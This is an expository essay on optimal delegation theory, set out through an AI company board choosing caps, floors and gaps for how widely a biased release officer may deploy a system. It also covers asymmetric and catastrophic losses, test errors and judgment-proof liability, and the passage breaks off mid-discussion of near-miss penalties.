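# Delegating Safety Decisions When Losses Are Catastrophic, Irreversible or One-Sided

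## The delegation problem and its standard answer

Delegation theory is the branch of economics concerned with how much freedom someone with authority should give to a better-informed person who wants something slightly different. For example, the board of an AI company must decide how widely to release a new system, with options ranging from a closed trial with a few dozen testers to open access. The right choice depends on how dangerous the system is, which the directors cannot judge but their release officer can, because the officer's team ran the tests. However, the officer's bonus and standing grow with the number of users, so whatever the tests show, the officer would choose a slightly wider release than the directors would if they understood the results. The board therefore wastes the officer's knowledge if it dictates the release, but gets a release that is always somewhat too wide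 if it leaves the decision entirely to the officer.

The board is the *principal*, who holds authority and sets the limits. The officer is the *delegate*, who has the information and chooses within those limits. (Most of the economics papers write "agent", a word that now means something else in AI.) The *state* is the fact that determines the best action, here how safe the system is, and only the delegate sees it. The *action* is how far the company releases the system, with higher actions riskier. The *bias*, b, is the gap between the actions the delegate and the principal prefer in the same state. The release officer is an *upward-biased* delegate, who prefers a higher action than the board does. A *cautious* delegate prefers a lower one. Before the delegate acts, the principal announces a *delegation set*, the list of permitted actions. *Discretion* is how much of that list the delegate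 can actually use. Under *interval delegation*, the list is one unbroken range, which may have only a cap or only a floor.

### Why the principal cannot just pay for good choices

The theory rules out the obvious remedy of making the delegate's pay depend on the action. Suppose the officer's loss is (a−θ−b)², where a is the action and θ the state, and the board docks the officer 2b for every unit of action. The officer then minimises (a−θ−b)² + 2ba by choosing a = θ, the action the board wants. Because the charge cancels the bias, the board can permit every action.

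Such payments are often unavailable. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, give the example of a regulator who sets the prices a monopoly may charge but may be legally barred from exchanging money with it. They note that social or ethical considerations can discourage payments in other settings. A safety regulator that charged a per-user fee for permission to release more widely would probably face both legal and ethical objections. Whether payments are available can change which regulation is best. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs* (2022), Amador and Bagwell find that a simple price cap can be the best possible regulation when no money changes hands, but is not the best in the standard model with transfers.

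Without payments, the principal can design little besides the list of permitted actions. The board could instead ask for a report and promise a particular action in response to each possible report. But an officer who knows the promise will send whichever report leads to the action they like best, so the result is the same as letting the officer choose from a list of those actions.

### The uniform example

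In the textbook case, the state θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal's loss from action a is (a−θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The delegate's ideal action is θ+b, where b is positive and the same in every state. On this scale, 0 can represent no release outside the laboratory and 1 the widest release the board could ever want.

Suppose the board permits every action up to a cap c. If the officer's ideal action lies below the cap, the officer takes it and the board loses b². If it lies above, the officer chooses c. The cap therefore binds in states above c−b. Moving it slightly changes the action only in those states, so the board should set it equal to its own average ideal action across them. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state this rule for a much wider class of payoffs and distributions, where the best cap is the action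 the principal would choose knowing only that the cap binds.

The cap binds in states from c−b to 1. If the state is uniformly distributed, the mean of these states is (c−b+1)/2. Setting c equal to that mean gives c = 1−b, so the cap binds in states above 1−2b. The action is too high by b at the bottom of this range and too low by b at the top, and the errors average to zero.

In a share 1−2b of cases the officer is free and the board loses b². In the remaining share, 2b, the error runs evenly from +b to −b, so the average loss is b²/3. The board's total expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. For b = 0.1 that is about 0.0087, against 0.010 if the officer has full freedom. If the board ignores the officer, its best choice is to fix the action at 0.5, the average state, and its expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.083. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the officer's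 knowledge. The cap of 0.9 reduces the loss under full freedom by a further 13 percent.

Larger biases change the picture:

| Bias b | Best cap | Range the delegate can use | Loss, full freedom | Loss, best cap | Loss, fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

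At b = 0.3, giving the officer full freedom is already worse than ignoring the officer, but the cap is better than either. At b = 0.5, the officer wants at least 0.5 even in the most dangerous state, so the officer would never use permission to go lower, and the cap amounts to a fixed action. The example needs no floor, because an upward-biased delegate never goes too low unless the cap forces it. If the delegate is biased toward caution, the board instead sets a floor equal to the size of the bias and no cap.

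All this assumes that the board keeps its promise not to overrule the officer, which can be hard. When an officer with a bias of 0.1 chooses 0.6, the directors can infer that the state is 0.5 and would then prefer to cut the release to 0.5. An officer who expected this would ask for a larger release, and the directors could no longer infer the state from the request. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a principal who can always overrule and who deals with a long succession of delegates. Below the cap, the action differs from the principal's preferred one by exactly the bias, b, and at the cap it is already right on average, so the principal never gains more than b² by overruling. If the principal values future dealings enough to forgo that gain, the ideal cap works without a binding contract. Otherwise, the principal must limit the delegate to a few separate actions.

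### Why one unbroken range

The board could also remove the middle options. It might allow only a small trial or a broad release, hoping that an officer who wants to go slightly further than the board would like will settle for the trial. Some officers would, but others would choose the broad release.

Suppose b is still 0.1 and the board keeps the cap of 0.9, but also bans every action between 0.4 and 0.6. An officer whose ideal is 0.45 drops to 0.4. The board wanted 0.35, so its error shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 and its loss falls by 0.0075. An officer whose ideal is 0.55 moves up to 0.6. The board wanted 0.45, so its error grows from 0.10 to 0.15 and its loss rises by 0.0125. With a uniform state, the moves down and up are equally likely and equally large, so the average action doesn't change. But the actions are more spread out, which increases the expected squared loss. Across all states,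 the ban raises the expected loss from 0.0087 to 0.0093.

The uniform distribution matters here. If f is the density of the state (how thickly probability lies around a given value) and f′ is its slope, cutting a narrow gap of width g out of the permitted range adds roughly (f + bf′)g³/12 to the principal's loss. The f term is the loss from the added spread in actions, and it is always positive. The bf′ term reflects which end of the gap delegates choose. If the density falls as the state rises, more of the affected cases lie in the lower half of the gap, so more delegates move down than up, and the average action moves toward the principal's ideal. A gap helps the principal only where the density falls steeply enough for this gain to outweigh the loss from spread. Amador and Bagwell identify the same two effects for payoffs that need not be quadratic.

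Alonso and Matouschek turned this into a test in their 2004 draft, for a constant bias and quadratic losses. Let F(θ) be the probability that the state is θ or lower, f(θ) the corresponding density, and b the bias. If F(θ) + b·f(θ) rises throughout, a cap is the best delegation set of any shape. The uniform distribution always passes this test. A distribution with a single hump passes if its variance is large relative to the bias, and any smooth distribution passes if the bias is small enough. If F(θ) + b·f(θ) falls throughout, the principal should not delegate at all.

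In their example of failure, low states are the most likely and the density decays exponentially on a scale β. The test compares b with β. Suppose a board believes that nearly every system it builds calls for a very narrow release, with β = 0.05, and its officer has a bias of b = 0.1. The board's expected loss is about 0.0025 if it fixes the action near 0.05, and 0.010 if it leaves the officer free to choose. The officer still knows things that the board does not, but the state varies so little that this knowledge reduces the loss by less than the bias adds.

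### From Holmström to Alonso and Matouschek

Bengt Holmström defined the problem in 1977 and published the theory in 1984 as *On the Theory of Delegation*. He proved that a best delegation set exists. Later authors disagree slightly about what else he proved. Ball and Gao write that he proved a single interval optimal in the uniform example, while Alonso and Matouschek wrote in 2004 that he had only searched among intervals. Amador and Bagwell's account partly reconciles these claims. They write that most of Holmström's examples assume an interval, but that in one, with quadratic preferences, he showed that an interval beats every other set.

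Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, kept the uniform state and quadratic losses but let the bias vary linearly with the state. They derived every rule that a delegate would follow. Under such a rule, the delegate gets either his preferred action or a constant action in each range of states, and the action jumps where two constant ranges meet. An interval is still best if the bias does not depend too strongly on the state. Otherwise the best set contains just two actions and the outcome jumps between them, as Melumad and Shibano report for cases of strong disagreement.

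The reason is easiest to see with a sluggish delegate, one who would widen the release only slightly when the facts justify widening it a great deal. Such an officer barely responds to the test results when free to choose anywhere in a range, but has to make the large move the board wants when the only options are far apart. In the uniform case, an interval stops being the best rule for the principal once the delegate's ideal moves less than half as fast as the principal's. This failure comes from disagreement about *how much the evidence should matter*, and a constant preference for somewhat wider releases does not cause it.

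*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives the fullest treatment under quadratic losses. It allows general distributions of the state and a bias that varies continuously with the state, and it gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an interval to be optimal. For a delegate with a constant upward bias, a cap must meet two conditions. In the states where the delegate chooses freely, F(θ) + b·f(θ) must never fall, so that a gap in the middle would not help. In the states where the cap binds, adding a separate, higher option must not help. This holds if, at each such state, the delegate's ideal is at least as high as the principal's average ideal over that state and all higher ones, with equality where the cap starts to bind. In the uniform example this means θ+b ≥ (θ+1)/2, which is true for every state from 1−2b upward.

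These conditions hold whenever the two parties' preferences are close enough. Alonso and Matouschek also found that a delegate whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion. In the table above, the usable range shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 to zero as the bias grows. Ball and Gao obtain the same result outside the quadratic case, finding that the best cap falls if the delegate's bias rises in every state.

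Economists have since applied the framework to tariff agreements, fiscal rules, savings and the certification of quality, among other things. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025) note in *Generalized Delegation* that it is less well understood when sets with gaps are optimal, and they give general conditions that cover short menus and mixtures of menus and ranges.

### Few states, and a delegate who has yet to learn

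A single range of permitted actions may not be the best rule even when losses are quadratic and the bias is constant, for example when the state can take only a few values. Suppose that tests can only pass or fail a system, that the board wants action 1 after a pass and 0 after a fail, and that the officer wants 0.1 more in each case. If the board permits the whole range from 0 to 1, the officer picks 0.1 after a fail. If it permits only 0 and 1, the officer picks 0 after a fail and 1 after a pass, which is exactly what the board wants. Excluding the actions in between does the board no harm because it never wants any of them.

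Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, solve this problem for any number of equally spaced, equally likely states. Whenever delegation is worthwhile, the best set leaves out some intermediate actions, and the delegate never gets exactly what he wants. At biases where delegation helps but cannot fully satisfy the principal, a slight increase in bias usually shifts all the permitted actions upward instead of shrinking the set. This model may fit a board whose evaluations sort systems into three or four risk grades better than the textbook model does. If so, a list of release tiers could serve the board better than a range.

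The textbook delegate also knows the state from the outset, whereas a real release officer has to commission tests. Ball and Gao study a delegate who must spend effort to learn the state and may fail. An officer who can fall back on an acceptable default has less reason to investigate. If the officer's bias is small, the best set of permitted actions has a cap and also excludes actions close to the one the officer would choose without test results, which makes staying uninformed less attractive. Depending on how much effort learning takes, the board may even prefer a slightly biased officer to an unbiased one. Without test results, the board and a biased officer would choose different actions, so the board loses less by ruling out the officer's default. The rule that closer preferences earn more discretion is therefore most reliable when the delegate already has the facts.

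### The assumptions behind the cap

The standard result assumes quadratic loss, though people sometimes describe it as needing only *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each party has one ideal action and is worse off the further the action moves from it on either side. Quadratic loss is a much stronger assumption, because it fixes how fast losses grow and makes them grow at the same rate in both directions. In their main analysis, Alonso and Matouschek impose it only on the principal, and the delegate's preferences need only be single-peaked and symmetric. A delegate who knows the state takes the permitted action nearest to his ideal, so only his ranking of actions matters. The principal has to weigh errors in some states against errors in others, so the size of each loss matters too. A board that counts a release one step too wide as a hundred times worse than one a step too narrow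 still has single-peaked preferences, but the cap of 1−b is no longer right for it.

That number depends on losses being symmetric. In the uniform example, the best cap leaves the action too high in half of the states where it binds and too low in the other half, which is a good balance only if overshooting and undershooting by the same amount are equally harmful.

Quadratic payoffs are also *concave*, meaning that each further step away from the ideal lowers the payoff by more than the step before, so spreading the actions out does harm. Tanner's *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (2018) shows that when the principal does not know how biased the delegate is, one cap for everybody beats offering different delegates different terms, provided the principal's payoff is concave enough. A sharp safety limit breaks the concavity assumption, even if the board's preferences remain single-peaked,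 because the loss jumps at the limit and may grow only slowly beyond it.

The uniform state always lies between 0 and 1, so the worst possible error is modest and every average is finite. If the state has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve, a few extreme states can dominate the average that sets the cap, or that average may not exist.

The model also has a single date. The delegate acts once and the loss follows, so nobody can wait for better information, and a release that the company can withdraw is treated the same as one that it cannot. The model further assumes that the principal knows the distribution of the state, though not the state itself. To compute the cap, the directors need the mean of all the states in which it would bind, and they may have no defensible way to estimate that mean for a new kind of AI system.

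## Harm that is worse on one side

A company that releases an AI system too narrowly loses some customers and delays some benefits, but if it releases the system too widely, people may get hurt. A board that cares more about the second error can still use a cap, but it needs a different one.

This illustration, which uses worked figures rather than published results, keeps the uniform example and changes only the board's loss. The loss is still (a−θ)² when the release is too narrow (a < θ), but it is λ(a−θ)², with λ greater than 1, when the release is too wide (a > θ). With λ = 25, releasing 0.1 too widely is as bad as releasing 0.5 too narrowly. A board that knew the state would still choose a = θ, so the officer's bias is unchanged.

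### The cap falls quickly

Suppose the officer wants θ+b and the board is thinking of raising its cap c slightly, which matters only in the states above c−b, where the cap binds. In the states just below c, the release is already too wide, by anything from 0 to b, and raising the cap makes it wider still. Summed over those states, the extra loss per unit of cap is λb². In the states above c the release is too narrow, by anything up to 1−c, and the saving per unit of cap is (1−c)². The best cap makes the two equal:

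c = 1 − b√λ

When λ = 1, the cap is 1−b, as in the symmetric case. With b = 0.1, raising λ from 1 to 25 lowers the cap from 0.9 to 0.5. The cap then binds in every state above 0.4, and in five-sixths of those states the release is narrower than the board would like. The board accepts many small losses from undershooting to avoid large losses from a few overshoots.

The board's expected loss is then 0.15. Two-thirds of it comes from states below 0.4, where the cap does not bind and the officer always overshoots by 0.1. Under the old cap of 0.9, the expected loss would be about 0.21. If the officer had full freedom, it would be 0.25, which is worse than the 0.23 the board would get by ignoring the officer and fixing the release at one-sixth.

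| λ | Best cap, upward-biased officer | Expected loss | Best floor, cautious officer | Expected loss | Best fixed action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.33 | 0.148 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 0.231 |
| 81 | 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.270 |

(All rows use a bias of 0.1 in one direction or the other.)

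At λ = 81 the cap reaches 0.1, the narrowest release the officer ever wants, so it amounts to a fixed action.

The cap depends on the officer's bias b and the asymmetry λ only through the product b√λ, so halving the bias offsets a fourfold increase in λ. An officer with a bias of 0.02 keeps some discretion until λ reaches about 2,400. A board that considers overshoot very harmful can tighten the cap, or it can reduce the bias by changing how it pays and promotes the officer. Reducing the bias makes more use of the officer's knowledge than tightening the cap does.

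### The floor falls too

Now suppose that the officer is cautious and wants θ−b. The board's worry is that releases will be too narrow, so it sets a floor. Raising the floor f slightly helps in the states where the officer undershoots, by b² in total, and hurts in the safest-to-forbid states near zero, where the floor forces the release too wide, by λf². The best floor is therefore

f = b/√λ

With b = 0.1 and λ = 25, the floor falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The expected loss is about 0.009, compared with 0.010 with no floor, so the board gains little by constraining this officer.

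The same λ thus removes an upward-biased officer's freedom to go further and gives a cautious officer more freedom to hold back. A rule of "less discretion when the stakes are high" would be wrong for the cautious officer, because forcing that officer to release more widely risks the error the board most wants to avoid.

The formulas also imply that a cautious officer with a bias of b√λ gives the board the same expected loss as an upward-biased officer with a bias of b, if each works under the best limit and both read the test results equally well. At λ = 25, the board should be indifferent between an officer who always wants to go 0.1 too far and one who always wants to stop 0.5 short.

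### An interval does not require quadratic loss

The weighted loss is no longer a single quadratic, which makes the formulas longer, but economists have proved that intervals are optimal for many non-quadratic payoffs. One example comes from *veto bargaining*, where a proposer offers a menu and the other party picks from it or keeps the status quo. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that if the proposer's loss grows in proportion to the error, an interval is optimal whenever the density of the other party's type has a single peak.

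Amador and Bagwell give the most widely used general conditions. In their model, the state θ has a continuous distribution on a bounded range, with a positive density throughout. The delegate's payoff is θa + g(a), where g is strictly concave, so the delegate prefers higher actions in higher states. The principal's payoff w(θ,a) can be any function that is concave in the action and has a second derivative. They do not restrict the direction of the bias.

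The conditions depend on a number κ (kappa), which compares how sharply the two parties' payoffs bend. It is the smallest value, across all states and actions, of the second derivative of the principal's payoff divided by that of the delegate's. If κ is large, the principal dislikes spread-out actions strongly compared with the delegate, and gaps are unattractive.

Two conditions mostly determine whether the principal can improve on a cap that starts to bind at state θ_H. As in Alonso and Matouschek's quadratic version, the first rules out any benefit from a gap in the permitted actions below the cap, and the second rules out any benefit from allowing an extra action above it. Here w′ denotes the principal's gain from a slightly higher action.

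- **(c1)** In the states where the delegate chooses freely, κF(θ) − w′·f(θ) must never fall, with w′ measured at the delegate's preferred action.
- **(c2)** For every state θ above θ_H, κ(θ−θ_H) must be at least as large as the average of w′ at the cap over all states above θ. The two sides must be equal at θ_H itself.

With quadratic losses and a constant bias, κ = 1 and w′ = −b, so (c1) becomes the earlier requirement that F(θ) + b·f(θ) not fall as θ rises.

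Amador and Bagwell's Proposition 3 gives a shorter test for cases where the two parties' disagreement depends only on the action, not on the state. Suppose the delegate always wants to go at least as far as the principal does, and that at some intermediate cap the action is right on average in the states where the cap binds. Then a cap is the best delegation set of any shape if the density of the state never falls and κ is at least 1/2. A matching result for floors requires a density that never rises.

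Here the officer weighs the company's own interests correctly but ignores harm to outsiders. If that harm depends only on how wide the release is, and each further step does at least as much damage as the last, then the board's payoff is at least as curved as the officer's and κ is at least 1. Suppose the officer's loss from a release of width a in state θ is (a−θ)²/2, and outsiders suffer a further a²/4. The officer wants a = θ, the board wants two-thirds of that, and κ is 1.5. If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, the board does best to let the officer choose any width up to 0.5, because its own ideal width averages 0.5 over the states where that cap binds (0.5 to 1).

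Proposition 3 also holds when the principal can demand *money burning*, a wasteful burden that falls equally on both parties. For example, a board might allow an exceptionally wide release only after months of pointless paperwork. In the case just described, adding such a requirement would not improve on the cap alone.

Amador and Bagwell developed these results to explain tariff agreements. Members of the World Trade Organization promise not to exceed agreed tariff ceilings, and many set their tariffs below them. In the model, this arrangement is the best available rule for governments that privately learn how much pressure their domestic industries are applying. The result holds for several kinds of demand, including some that give payoffs far from quadratic.

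### Testing the weighted loss

Proposition 3 does not apply to the λ example, because the extra harm depends on whether the action exceeds the state. The example must be checked against (c1) and (c2) directly.

The curvature of the board's loss is λ times as large for overshoots as for undershoots, and it changes abruptly at a = θ. The loss therefore has no second derivative there, but Amador and Bagwell's assumptions require one. Smoothing the change over a very narrow band of errors solves this and moves the cap by a negligible amount.

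Halving both parties' losses, which affects nobody's choices, puts the example in the right form. The smallest curvature ratio comes from the undershoot side, so κ is 1 however large λ is. Condition (c1) requires θ + λb not to fall as θ rises, which is always true. Condition (c2) is more demanding. Just above the state where the cap starts to bind, it reduces to

1 + √λ ≥ λ

This holds only up to λ ≈ 2.6. At λ = 25 the condition fails badly, since the left side is 6.

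The cap alone is still better for the board than the alternative that (c2) is meant to rule out, in which the board keeps its cap of 0.5 but also allows one wider release, at 0.7. When the state is 0.5, the officer's ideal release is 0.6, so the officer is indifferent between 0.5 and 0.7. In every higher state, the officer chooses 0.7. This is an improvement when the state is near 1, but in states just above 0.5 the release is almost 0.2 too wide. Overall, the board's expected loss rises from 0.150 to 0.184. At every λ above 1 for which the officer has any discretion, adding any single option above the best cap raises the expected loss if the officer ever uses it.

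Condition (c2) fails because κ is a worst case. It measures the board's dislike of spread only on the undershoot side, where that dislike is weakest, and so omits the heavy penalty on the overshoots that an extra option would cause. Amador and Bagwell prove that their conditions are *sufficient* for all the payoffs in their model, so the cap is best whenever they hold. They prove them *necessary* only where the curvature ratio is the same at every state and action, as it is with ordinary quadratic losses. For other payoffs, if the conditions fail, the cap may or may not be best.

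### Gaps add risk, and an unknown bias lowers the cap

A gap in the middle of the range does not help either. With a uniform state, it spreads the errors out while leaving their average at b. Tanner's *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that this spread hurts any principal with a strictly concave payoff, not just one with quadratic losses.

Tanner assumes symmetric losses, but this step also holds without symmetry. At λ = 25 and b = 0.1, banning a stretch 0.2 wide raises the average loss in the affected states from 0.25 to 0.33. The gap adds more loss than in the symmetric case because every error it spreads out is an overshoot.

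The loss from gaps also explains Tanner's finding that one cap can serve delegates of unknown bias. The board could offer several sets of rules, hoping that officers with different biases would choose different ones. Simple ranges cannot separate the officers usefully, because the board would like the more biased officer to accept a lower cap, but that officer most wants a high one. The board has to put a gap below the higher cap to make it unattractive to the more biased officer.

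Whether the board should offer a menu with a gap or set one cap for everybody depends on how fast the loss accelerates as the error grows. Tanner studies losses equal to the size of the error raised to some power, with a uniformly distributed state. If the power is 2 or more, one cap is best, regardless of how many biases are possible or how probable each is. If the power is below 2 and all the biases are below one-half, the board does better with a menu that includes a gap.

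In one of Tanner's examples, the loss is simply the size of the error, and the officer's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A board that gives every officer the range from 0.1 to 0.7 can do better by offering a choice between that range without the actions between 0.4 and 0.6, and the range from 0.4 to 0.69. The less biased officer takes the first option because it includes narrow releases. The more biased officer hardly ever wants a narrow release and accepts the slightly lower cap to avoid the gap. The gap does not make the board worse off, because with this loss an error of 0.2 is twice as bad as an error of 0.1. With quadratic or steeper losses, the risk added by the gap outweighs what the board gains from the lower cap.

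Tanner's result suggests that a board that fears large overshoots should publish a single cap rather than negotiate terms with each officer. Tanner does not prove this for lopsided losses, though the harm caused by gaps suggests the same conclusion.

To set a common cap in the weighted example, the board replaces b² in the formula with its average over the possible biases. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the average bias is still 0.1, but at λ = 25 the best common cap is 0.44 instead of 0.5. Uncertainty about the bias is itself a reason for a lower cap, because the more biased officer does a disproportionately large share of the damage.

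### When a gap is worth having

Gaps can still be optimal when the state is not uniform or when the two parties respond very differently to the evidence. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) shows which shapes are possible by linking delegation to *persuasion*, where the principal lets the other party choose any action but controls what that party learns. The paper proves that each delegation problem has a matching persuasion problem with the same solution, so a method for solving one also solves the other. The 2025 version extends this result to rules that involve chance.

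The shape of the best delegation set then depends on the curvature of a single function. With quadratic losses and a constant upward bias, the slope of that function is F(θ) + b·f(θ).

| As the state rises, F(θ) + b·f(θ) | Best delegation set |
|---|---|
| rises throughout | one unbroken range |
| falls throughout | at most two separate actions |
| rises, then falls | a range, and possibly one separate action above it |
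| falls, then rises | a range, and possibly one separate action below it |

With a bias of 0.1, the sum falls only where the density shrinks by more than about 10 percent for every 0.01 rise in the state. A board might expect such a steep drop if it thought nearly all systems were too dangerous for more than a small trial, while the few exceptions could be anywhere on the scale. The best rule might then allow one standard trial and a range of much wider releases.

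This theory covers payoffs in which the effects of the state and the action on the marginal payoff can be separated. Quadratic and some other losses qualify, but the λ loss does not, because the weight on an error depends on the state and the action together. The table therefore doesn't show how a gap would perform when overshoot is much worse than undershoot.

Amador and colleagues' 2025 theorem instead starts from a proposed delegation set and gives conditions that guarantee no other set is better. For a simple cap, these conditions are the same as (c1) and (c2), with the same κ, so the λ example fails them too when λ is above 2.6. The theorem is more useful for confirming that a set with a gap is optimal.

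In one example, a principal wants action 0 in low states and action 1 in high ones, with a short transition in the middle. The delegate wants the action to rise steadily with the state. If the transition runs from state 0.375 to 0.625, the best set permits only actions from 0 to about 0.07 and from about 0.93 to 1. A board would have such preferences if a half-wide release carried most of the danger of a full one but few of its benefits. Its officer, left free, would choose many of these half-measures, but the gap in the permitted set forces the officer to choose an action near 0 or near 1.

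In a variation of the example, the principal is more averse to errors in some of the states where the delegate chooses freely, up to twice as averse at the two ends of the scale. The best set does not change. This is reassuring for a board that is unsure how heavily to weigh errors in the most extreme cases, but the extra weight applies equally to errors in both directions.

A gap can also appear because the principal cannot remove one of the delegate's options. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk study a regulator who limits the prices of a monopolist that can choose to shut down. With linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs, the best rule is a price cap, with shutting down as a separate option above it. The cap is higher than it would be if the regulator could force the firm to operate at a loss, because a firm that closes benefits nobody. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*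 (2025) finds a similar rule for a principal who always wants a higher action than the delegate does. The delegate may choose any action above a floor or take one of a list of outside options.

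## A catastrophe beyond a limit that only the delegate can see

In the weighted example, harm grew smoothly as the release went further past the ideal. Some dangers have a threshold instead. A system might do no harm while a few thousand vetted customers use it, but lead to disaster once criminals can get it. The officer may be the only person who knows how far the company can extend the release before that happens.

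The following example uses invented figures and is not a published result. The state θ is now a safe limit, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A release of width a gives both the public and the officer a benefit of a. If a exceeds θ, the public also loses K, while the officer loses only k, which is smaller than both K and 1. The board cares about the public's payoff. Both losses can be averages. For example, if crossing the limit leads to disaster one time in ten and the public loses 100 in a disaster, K is 10.

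### The best cap equals the officer's stake

Suppose the board permits every release up to a cap c. If the limit θ is above the cap, the officer chooses c and there is no catastrophe. If the limit is below the cap, the officer can stop at the limit, for a payoff of θ, or cross it. The penalty k is the same however far past the limit the release goes, so an officer who crosses it goes all the way to the cap, for a payoff of c − k. The officer therefore crosses the limit only when it is more than k below the cap.

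With k = 0.4 and a cap of 1, the officer gambles whenever the limit is below 0.6. Systems with limits this low are the most dangerous, but the officer gambles on them because stopping at the limit would bring so little benefit.

A cap of k or less removes the temptation, since gambling then brings the officer nothing. Up to that point a higher cap only lets the officer use more of the safe range, so the board should go at least as far as k. Raising the cap beyond k has two effects. In a share 1−k of states the officer already chooses the cap, safely or as a gamble, and the wider release adds 1−k per unit of cap. But where the limit is exactly k below the cap, the officer switches from stopping to gambling, which adds k in benefit and costs K. The total effect per unit of cap is

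(1 − k) + (k − K) = 1 − K

This is negative whenever K is above 1. The best cap is then exactly k, whether the catastrophe costs 2 or 2 million. With k = 0.4:

| Cap | Chance of crossing the limit | Expected payoff, K = 2 | Expected payoff, K = 10 | Expected payoff, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 | −0.58 | −9.58 |
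| 1 | 0.6 | −0.28 | −5.08 | −59.08 |

The average payoff at the best cap is k − k²/2, or 0.32. A board that knew the limit would always choose it and would average 0.5. The difference of 0.18 comes entirely from systems that could safely have gone beyond the cap of 0.4. A board that ignored the officer and fixed the release at a would cross the limit with probability a and average a(1−K), so it could do no better than releasing nothing, for a payoff of 0.

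The size of the catastrophe does matter if the board misjudges the officer's stake, k. Suppose the real stake is 0.3 and the board sets the cap at 0.4. With K = 100, the expected payoff is about −9.6. The opposite mistake, a cap of 0.3 for an officer whose stake is 0.4, lowers the expected payoff by only 0.065. An unsure board should therefore set the cap close to the lowest stake it considers plausible.

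The exact figure also depends on the uniform distribution. If the board knows that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, it can raise the cap to 0.6 without provoking a gamble. No distribution justifies a cap below k.

### Fewer options mean more gambling

Amador and Bagwell's theorem does not cover this example, because the public's payoff is not concave. An unbroken range is still best, for a simpler reason.

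With a cap of 0.6 and k = 0.4, the officer gambles when the limit is below 0.2. If the board also bans every release between 0.1 and 0.3, an officer who sees a limit of 0.25 can no longer stop there. The widest safe release still allowed is 0.1, which is worth less to the officer than the 0.2 from gambling, so the officer gambles too. The ban therefore raises the chance of crossing the limit from 20 to 30 percent.

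The same holds for any list of permitted actions with the same cap. Removing an option below the cap never improves the officer's best safe choice. It can lead an officer who would have stopped to gamble instead, or make a cautious release narrower than it had to be, but it never leads an officer who would have gambled to stop. So the board does at least as well with the full range in every state, whatever the distribution. Since the best cap is k, the range from 0 to k is at least as good as any other list, though this argument doesn't cover lotteries over caps. A floor is especially harmful because it forces the officer across any limit below it.

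### When the officer's reading is wrong

So far the officer has known the limit exactly. Suppose instead that with a small probability ε the test result is unrelated to the true limit, and the officer cannot tell when this has happened. An officer who relies on such a result and releases to width a crosses the true limit with probability a. Every release of width a therefore has a probability εa of crossing the limit because of a bad test result, and its expected value to the board is a(1 − εK).

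For any cap low enough to prevent deliberate gambling, the board's expected payoff becomes

(1 − εK)(c − c²/2)

The highest such cap, k(1−ε)/(1−εk), is barely below k. For k = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.398. The first factor matters much more. It is positive only if εK is below 1, and if it is negative, the board should permit no release. With a one percent error rate, delegation is worth 0.29 to the board when K is 10, 0.16 when K is 50, and nothing when K is 100.

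The best cap therefore barely changes as the catastrophe grows, until K reaches 1/ε and delegating is no longer worthwhile. The cap can neutralise the officer's bias at any K, but it cannot make the tests more accurate.

Better incentives do little about these errors. An officer with a stake k just above 1 would never gamble deliberately, even without a cap, but would still trust the tests. A release of width a is worth a(1 − εk) to the officer, which is positive as long as k is below 1/ε. At a one percent error rate, the stake would have to be above 100 before the officer held back for fear of a bad reading. A second test would help more. If the board requires the officer to obey the lower of two readings, a disaster can happen only when both are wrong. With a one percent error rate on each test, the K the board can tolerate rises from 100 to roughly 10,000 if the tests fail independently.

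### Why the stake is small

The officer has less at stake than the public, partly because nobody can pay more than they own. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment behaves as though it were $30,000. For the same reason, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and then spend too little on making it safe.

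In the safe-limit example, suppose again that crossing the limit leads to disaster one time in ten and that a disaster costs 100. A company with assets of 4 can lose at most 4, so k is 0.4 while K is 10. Making the company liable for the full 100 would not raise k, because a disaster would already take all its assets. Doubling its assets would double k to 0.8.

The size of the stake matters relative to what the company gains. If a company would gain $100 billion from the widest release and lose $40 billion, on average, by crossing the limit, its k is 0.4. If the market grows and the gain rises to $400 billion, k falls to 0.1, even though the company is no poorer.

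### What liability, capital and insurance can do

Some penalties are not limited to the company's own assets. Shavell lists liability for parent companies or others who control the injurer, and criminal punishment for people whom losing money would not deter. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts also penalise near misses. Suppose that crossing the limit causes a disaster one time in a hundred and a contained incident one time in five. A company with assets of 4 then expects to lose 0.04 from disasters. A fine of 2 for each contained incident, which the company can afford, adds 0.4 to its expected loss from crossing the limit.

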